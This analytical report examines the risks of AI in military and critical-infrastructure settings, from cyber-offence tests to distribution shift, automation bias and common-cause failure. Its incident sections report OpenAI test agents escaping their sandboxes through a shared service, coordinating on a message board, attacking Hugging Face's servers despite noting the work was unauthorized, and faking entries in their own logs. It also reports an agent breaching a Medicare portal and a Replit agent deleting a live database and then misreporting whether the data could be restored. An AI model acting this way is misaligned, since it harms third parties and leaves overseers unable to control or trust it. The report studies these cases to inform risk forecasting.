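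The Zero Energy result is the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. Given only a goal, the models invented and tested their own methods of attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours, which may be for the fastest run.

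The range had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no real users and none of the cloud services most companies rely on. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets or human help could improve them. That is reasonable for a network that no one is defending, but the models might do worse against a company whose staff respond to attacks.

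Tests on real products show a similar improvement but clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the company's easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. The difficulty labels are probably rough, since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

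Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. One of their arguments, noted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This makes Mythos Preview less exceptional, but it also means more than one company could build such a model.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that Zero Energy does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Even a small share would matter at these prices, because an attacker who spent $168 on each of 1,000 networks and got into 1% of them would pay $16,800 per success.

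Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI has found that these models are four to six months behind the best models, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that this gap might not hold for the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

Canada, Britain and the European Commission disclosed AI-assisted attacks in November 2026. The Commission's attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a free tool that runs attacks largely by itself using a language model, and Italy and Switzerland warned of autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Canadian officials said that many of the weaknesses were well known and that AI had helped attackers find and use them faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government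 Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). These statements don't show how much of the work AI did.

Haigh's main advice is to take systems off the internet that don't need to be there and to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. He concedes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that only the urgency is new. A town waterworks with three operators and no security staff can probably disconnect systems but not fix weaknesses that quickly.

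### Is any of this a new kind of weakness?

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks. She thinks attacks matter more once commanders rely on the AI, and that its speed and opacity leave more room for human error. The experts she consulted rated people as the most vulnerable element, because of phishing, biased judgement and lost skills, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power last. Saltini, by contrast, argues that AI exposes armed forces to attack in ways that older equipment does not.

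Kunertova is right that attackers still want what spies have always wanted, which is to deceive, steal and disrupt. The Canadian case suggests that they can still do so through old weaknesses. She also acknowledges that instructions in ordinary language give attackers more ways in. But in the scenario she finds most plausible, disciplined security practice and reliable power keep the risks manageable. That seems too optimistic about prompt injection. Database programs once had a similar flaw, in which text that a user typed could act as a command, but programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that language models have no such separation and that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. If so, operators can only contain it, and a forecast should treat it differently from a weakness they can repair, whether or not it is new in kind.

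Neither Kunertova's study nor Saltini's article includes tests of military systems, so both sides lack evidence from the battlefield. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme to fill this gap. Its programme page, *SABER*, describes the operational risks as largely unknown because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. Earlier demonstrations mostly took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

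DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team, a group authorised to act as the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones in field exercises. The team will receive varying amounts of information about its targets, which should show how much an attacker needs to know, according to the agency's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The team also has to deal with several sensors at once. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says that testers have focused too much on the AI model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

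No findings from SABER appear to be public as of early December 2026. Kitware (2026), one of its contractors, announced a two-year, $4 million contract only in May. Bastian's plan allows four months for preparation, nine for the ground vehicles and nine for the drones. If the schedule began with that contract, the vehicle tests would end around June 2027 and the drone tests around March 2028. DARPA may keep the results secret. If it does, new requirements for backup sensors in vehicle contracts could be the first public sign of what the red team found.

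## How can integrated AI cause harm without an attacker?

AI can do serious harm even if nobody attacks it. A model may fail because the weather or the war has changed, and the person who should catch the mistake may have stopped checking. An AI agent may also do things that nobody authorised. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from experiments and from tests inside AI companies, because armed forces and utilities publish little about their own errors.

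### When conditions change

A machine-learning model learns patterns from past examples, and its developers usually test it on other examples from the same collection. A good score shows that the model works on similar cases, but a war or a storm can produce different ones.

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for finding missiles in images. Its developers had trained it on images one sensor took at an angle. It was right only about 25% of the time on images from a different sensor looking almost straight down, but gave its answers a confidence of about 90%. The false confidence may be worse than the errors, because busy analysts tend to check only the results the software marks as doubtful.

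An average score can hide this kind of failure. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise types of buildings and land use in satellite images from before 2013. The models were right about 60% of the time on other images from those years and 53% of the time on images from 2016 onwards. On the later images from Africa, they were right only 32% of the time.

The same thing happened to electricity forecasts in France during the first Covid-19 lockdown. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude found that the usual models performed badly because they relied on the calendar, the weather and past demand. The researchers improved the forecasts by letting the models adjust to their recent errors and by using data from Italy, which had locked down earlier. Adjusting to recent errors works for electricity because the true demand is known within hours. A targeting program may never get this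 feedback, since often nobody can visit the site after a strike.

A trial in normal weather is a weak test even if it lasts a year. Suppose a pump controller chooses a good setting on 99.5% of ordinary days but on only 60% of days with a severe storm, which occur twice a year. Its score for a typical year would be 99.3%, compared with 99.5% in a year without storms. Few managers would notice the difference, though a bad setting is 80 times as likely on a storm day. A better trial would report the results for storms separately and add simulated storms if the records contain too few.

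Software can also hand control back to a person when conditions look unfamiliar, but many systems may do so at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation that replies came late and waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

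### Why a person may not catch the mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. Students who had only the gauges responded correctly to 97% of the events they were supposed to notice. Students who also had a computer aid responded to only 59% of the events the aid missed. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, they followed it 65% of the time.

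Professionals make the same mistake. In a related experiment with airline pilots, every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine, although the other instruments looked normal. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that working air traffic controllers were better at spotting a potential collision with no aid than with an aid that had missed it. Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear plant study did not test this kind of failure.

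The depth of integration seems to matter too. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave volunteers an automated aid for a simulated military task in which they had to match weapons to targets quickly. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when the aid recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew least were slightly wary of it. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make automation bias worse. However, public experiments with serving soldiers and current AI are rare, and laboratory volunteers are not in physical danger when they decide.

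During the 2003 Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence crew shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, because they believed they were under attack. Their system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the system's rules for recognising such missiles were too broad. Patriot ran conventional software, not AI, but a person approving an AI's recommendation could be in the same position.

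More time helps the person approving a recommendation only if she has something to check it against. An officer who sees only the software's display can notice a contradiction on the screen, but not a truck that the software has mislabelled. She also needs to be able to refuse without being punished. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 are wrong. Working fast, the officer rejects five of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones, or about 50. Her commander will see that she is usually wrong when she overrules the software, and will probably tell her to do it less. But if the five errors would have killed civilians and the 50 mistaken rejections only caused delays, her reviews did more good than harm.

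Some experimental evidence also supports the warning by CISA and ASD's ACSC about lost manual skills. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Most could still handle the controls well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising a failed instrument. A waterworks operator might likewise remember how to close a valve but no longer know which one to close. Regular manual shifts would help preserve that knowledge.

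Evidence about skill loss from modern AI is more recent and less certain. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the clinics introduced an AI aid for other colonoscopies, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, but the result suggests that skills can fade within months.

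### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which requires each agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but all the agents shared a service for installing software.

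The agents misused that service to reach the internet and leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI-testing organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

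Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR explains that some tasks were unintentionally unsolvable because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents.

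The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. METR found that they had worked out how to generate the hidden codes within hours of setting up the board, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI did not include that check in its version of the test, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Early accounts of the motive were incomplete, including a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data.

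The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its software. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, traced the attack to its agents on July 20 and announced this on July 21.

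Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. One noted, "This is arguably unauthorized", but added that it still served the goal. Another paused because it was not supposed to harm real systems, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI treats this as a sign that agents can adopt goals from each other without enough suspicion.

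OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The June alarm worked, so better detection alone would not have been enough without someone who understood what the alarm meant and was willing to halt the test.

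The agents also faked entries in the records of their own actions. METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of them appeared to be small trials of the technique. An operator who depends on an agent's logs should therefore keep them somewhere the agent cannot write to.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose work they could not fully check. Their count of messages is probably more reliable than what they say about the motive. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

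### The Medicare portal

A smaller incident in June may be more relevant to ordinary organisations, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one government agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It got the server to carry out its instructions and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

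The portal's operators did not notice the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not report it until September 10, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff first read the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

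### What carries over to infrastructure

Neither case shows how often an agent at a power company would exceed its authority. Neither involved operational technology, and both agents were internal and lacked the usual safeguards. The Medicare agent was also part of a capability test, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but no outsider appears to have confirmed this. ExploitGym also rewards agents for breaking into software, which probably makes such behaviour more likely.

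The cases show that an agent can cross a boundary while pursuing an ordinary goal, and that an impossible goal may make this more likely. Suppose a waterworks tells an agent to keep the pressure in one district above a set level, and a main there bursts. The agent can't meet that goal with the district's own pumps. If its account also controls the next district's valves, it might take water from there, perhaps from a hospital. A technical limit on the account would protect better than an instruction, since some of OpenAI's agents noted that they were outside their task and went ahead anyway. The waterworks should also let the agent report that it has failed.

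The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote its notice about the Hugging Face incident partly for infrastructure operators. That seems right, even though the agents were being tested. Utilities also run shared services that many programs can reach, and few have as many security staff as OpenAI.

### Language models in simulated crises

An AI that only gives advice can still do harm if the advice is bad and the people who receive it are in a hurry. In one of the first experiments on this risk, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

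Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three of the highest levels.

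| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games. The 7% is one case, in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. The 14% is two cases, in which random accidents in the simulation turned GPT-5.2's already severe nuclear moves into all-out war. These accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one.

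The effect of deadlines may be more important for military staff. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit. Payne concedes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. An AI adviser with the same tendency could mislead a government by omitting compromise from the options it presents.

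*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger but simpler test. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

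Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but it used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games and in less than 2% of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use them. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to a 28% chance per game if the turns were independent. The rest may come from pressure building as the opponent also escalates. A single question therefore seems a poor test of how a model will behave over a long crisis.

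The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). That gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, so it isn't necessarily bias.

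There are good reasons to doubt that these rates would carry over to a real crisis. Payne's models played games that always ended with a winner, and he gave one of the two states a risk-taking leader. Jensen and colleagues gave models no option to consult an ally or ask for more information. When they let models reject all the options in a small sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19% of the time. Neither study compared the models with human players. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with national-security experts, in a fictional US-China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced.

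Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A more realistic danger than AI launching them itself is that a staff officer asks a model for options, gets an aggressive answer and passes it on without knowing that asking again a minute later might have produced a milder one. Asking several times and showing the commander how much the answers differ would reduce this risk, but it takes longer, and staff are most likely to skip it when they face a deadline.

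### Outages and military errors

Public cases in which AI clearly caused an outage are still few and mostly involve software companies. One is the crash of OpenAI's shared service on July 4. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

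The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt part of a system, which interrupted a cost-reporting service in China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee whose account had too many permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. The agent and the permissions may both have been at fault. The permissions made the deletion possible, but a careful engineer with the same permissions would probably not have deleted a working system.

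Claims about military errors are harder to check. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target from Lavender, an AI system they believed was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, staff could have caught few of Lavender's mistakes.

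On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 100 people, according to Iranian officials. Members of Congress asked whether AI had helped to choose the target. In March, press accounts of a preliminary US inquiry attributed the strike to outdated intelligence about a building that had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The accounts did not establish that AI played a part. An AI system using the same records could have made the same mistake, and a human approver who checked its recommendation against those records could have missed it.

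## When does one failure spread to many systems?

A fault in one control room often stays there. It spreads when many organisations rely on the same component, when one organisation depends on what another supplies, or when machines react to each other too fast for people to step in. AI can make each of these more likely, because a few companies supply most of the leading models and much of the computing power that runs them.

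### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose ten operators each have a 0.02 chance of a serious failure in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail that year is 0.02^10, or about 10^−17. Now suppose a tenth of each operator's failure probability comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty update to software they all use. That cause has a yearly probability of 0.002 and stops all ten at once, so the chance that all ten fail is about 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years.

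This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Nuclear engineers have used this calculation since the 1970s and call the shared fraction beta. A few years of outage records would probably not be enough to tell the two cases apart, since both average 0.2 operator failures a year.

The calculation is greatly simplified. A real faulty update would spare operators who had not installed it yet, and some causes would affect three or four operators instead of one or all. The figure for independent failures also counts outages at any time in the same year. If each outage lasts a day, the chance that all ten fall on the same day is nearer 10^−40. Beta is the number with the least evidence behind it. Nuclear plants can estimate it from decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody seems to have comparable records for AI.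 Even so, a beta of 1% would give a probability of 0.0002, vastly more than 10^−17.

AI could make every operator more reliable and still make a joint failure more likely. If it halves each operator's failure probability to 0.01, but half of that 0.01 comes from the shared model, the chance that all ten fail together rises from 0.002 to 0.005.

A second supplier helps if its faults are unrelated to the first one's. If each supplier serves five operators and has a 0.002 chance of a fault that makes all five fail, the chance that at least one group fails is about 0.004, double the chance with a single supplier. But the chance that all ten operators fail together drops from 0.002 to one in 250,000.

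Models from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The suppliers may also rent servers from the same cloud company. On October 20, 2025, a fault at an Amazon Web Services site in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, several British banks and Britain's tax authority. Amazon said two automated programs were managing the same internet address records. One applied an old plan late, and the other then deleted that plan, which left a major database service without an address. Engineers restored the address in about three hours, but systems that relied on the database took most of the day to recover. An operator therefore needs to know which companies its suppliers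 depend on.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

A supplier can also stop serving its customers because of a dispute, without any technical fault. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies doing classified work, according to a BBC report in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Claude also ran inside the Maven targeting system. The Pentagon had few alternatives. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI became the second company approved for classified settings only in the last week of February 2026.

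In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates that followed. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that Anthropic accept the term by February 27, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

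Thubron reports in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that a Pentagon official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". A commander cannot rely on software that might refuse a lawful order, whatever the reason. Anthropic replied that its two limits on use were narrow and had not affected any mission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said law and policy already barred both uses. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little in practice, and the real disagreement was about who decides. Anthropic's worry makes more sense if the rules could change, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies.

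The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply risk, and the courts split over them. On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under the first law and the wider government ban. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the whole justification was a four-page memo based on the claim that Anthropic kept a way into its models after deployment. The government later abandoned that claim. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noted Hegseth's earlier proposal to force the company to supply its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

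On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person". The majority held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's concern about reliability is a sensible reason to choose another supplier, but it is weak evidence that Claude is less secure than its rivals, whose developers also train them to refuse some requests.

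The department missed its deadline by about a month, and accounts of the migration conflict. On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael had a reason to make the move sound easy, and the anonymous sources included contractors who may have had their own interests.

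The ban also affected companies that had no part in the dispute. An investor in defence start-ups said 10 of his firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

In early December 2026 the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and contracts, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's other government business. On December 1, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its Mythos 5.2 security model to approved US public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, and no decision appears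 to be public. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Winning would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again, since even Lin wrote that it may choose its own suppliers.

### What seven months says about dependence

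The Pentagon took just over seven months, from February 27 to October 5, to stop using one supplier. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such tools are "not just plug and play". She seems right, but the switch may have been technically easier than its length suggests, because Hegseth had allowed six months for it and staff had reason to wait while the courts might still reverse the order.

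In another way, the seven-month switch makes the Pentagon look safer than it was, because Claude kept working throughout. A supplier's bankruptcy or long outage would come without notice. The important figure for a forecaster is the time an organisation needs to switch minus the notice it gets. For the Pentagon, that was about one month, but without notice it could have been as long as seven, unless other models or manual work had filled the gap.

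The switch also shows only how replaceable Claude was, not whether the Pentagon's analysts could still do the work without AI, because the Pentagon moved to other models. Better evidence of dependence is the BBC's account that the analysts kept using Claude during a war even though their own department had called it a security risk.

Michael now regards relying on one model as a mistake, and the department has signed agreements with several suppliers. These limit the harm from losing any one supplier, but not from a problem the suppliers share. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, one of the replacements, says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If a future defence secretary rejected those terms too, the department could lose its main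 supplier and the replacement for the same reason.

### How a failure crosses between sectors

Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds on April 28, 2025. Trains stopped, card payments failed, and phone networks weakened as the batteries at their masts ran down. Investigators traced the blackout to a surge in voltage, not to AI. Planners can map physical dependencies like these in advance, because each business knows roughly what it needs power for.

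AI adds links that such a map would miss. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, lists shared models, shared data and automated systems that act in step. For example, two utilities with no common power line can fail together because they use the same model.

The review divides the problem into five parts: new abilities for attackers and defenders, entry points through data and suppliers, spread between systems, loss of effective control, and the limited capacity of organisations to respond. Its main example is a power grid whose operators use an AI assistant that consults manuals and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks correct, and a tired operator accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, while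 other software reuses the same wrong information and delays the diagnosis. Describing this failure only as a poisoned document would leave out why it spread. The review is qualitative, so it can help a forecaster find such paths but not estimate how likely they are.

RAND has used a hypothetical campaign of cascading attacks to examine how disruption could spread from power to communications to military deployment. The table gives an invented example with the same stages.

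| Stage | What happens | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Attackers disable substations that serve a port and the railway leading to it | Attackers need fewer skilled people, and a controller used at many sites lets one method work at all of them |
| Communications | Phone masts run out of battery, and repair crews lose touch with their control room | Engineers lose access to cloud-based assistants when they most need them |
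| Deployment | The railway cannot reach its crews, and an army brigade's vehicles miss their ship | Planning software may find another route quickly, or may build a confident schedule from old data |

Suppose the brigade's base has enough fuel to run its generators for a week, but the phone masts have batteries for only eight hours. The deployment could then stall after eight hours even though the base still has power, and an assessment of the base alone would not reveal this.

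The first stage is plausible. In February 2024, US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt those organisations in a crisis. But the campaign in this example could fail at any stage, and armed forces rehearse for delays, so the example is more useful for finding weak points than for predicting the outcome of a war.

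AI would probably make the biggest difference at the power stage if many sites shared a controller, because attackers could then cause several local failures at once. At the deployment stage, AI could help either attackers or defenders. A planner that reroutes trains in minutes is valuable as long as staff can tell when it has stopped receiving data.

### Data centres and the power grid

The electric grid is coming to depend on AI, which itself depends on electricity. The data centres that run large models are also big enough to disturb the grid. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a power line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The failure and the automatic attempts to restore the line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, then disconnected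 from the grid almost at once.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, found that the data centres had switched themselves to backup power and that the utility had not disconnected anyone. Some of their protection systems were set to disconnect after three voltage dips within a minute. Each worked as designed, but because many used similar settings, they acted together. Supply suddenly exceeded demand, so the grid's frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to take equipment out of service to bring the voltage down. The data centres' staff later had to reconnect them by hand.

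Grid operators had planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of so much demand. Nobody lost power in this case, and no AI made a decision, but the same settings could remove much more demand as data centres grow.

A power failure can also disable AI that the grid operator relies on. Suppose the operator's forecasting model runs in a data centre on the same grid. The data centre's generators will keep it going through a short blackout, but a long one could use up their fuel or cut the communications link. The operator would then lose its forecasts while trying to restart the grid, so its restart plan should work without the cloud.

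AI controllers could act together just as the data centres did. Suppose ten waterworks, each with pumps that draw 5 megawatts, use the same software to move pumping to the cheapest hours. When the price falls at 2 a.m., all ten switch on within a second and add 50 megawatts of demand. Staff at each site would see nothing unusual, and the surge would be over before the grid operator could telephone any of them. A random delay of up to ten minutes at each site would slow the increase to about 5 megawatts a minute. This fix is cheap, but someone has to look at all ten sites together to see that it is needed.

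### From a forecast of integration to an estimate of risk

A forecast that 20 waterworks will let AI run their pumps by 2030 says nothing yet about harm. To estimate the harm, a forecaster needs five inputs:

- exposure, the number of operators whose AI could cause the harm (N);
- the yearly chance of a serious failure at each (p);
- the share of that chance that comes from a common cause (β, or beta);
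- the consequence, here the number of people each operator serves (C);
- the time needed to return to manual control.

The last input needs two values. An operator that fails alone can borrow staff from its neighbours, but it cannot do so when they have all failed too. If T1 is the number of days without proper service after a single failure and T2 the number after a common one, the expected loss per year is:

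N × p × C × [(1 − β) × T1 + β × T2]

The table applies this to three forecasts with invented numbers. It assumes that all the operators share one supplier and that each serves 20,000 people.

| | Some integration | Wide integration | Wide integration with drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators whose AI acts alone | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Yearly chance of failure at each | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share from a common cause | 10% | 30% | 30% |
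| Days to manual control after a single failure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days to manual control after a common failure | 5 | 5 | 1 |
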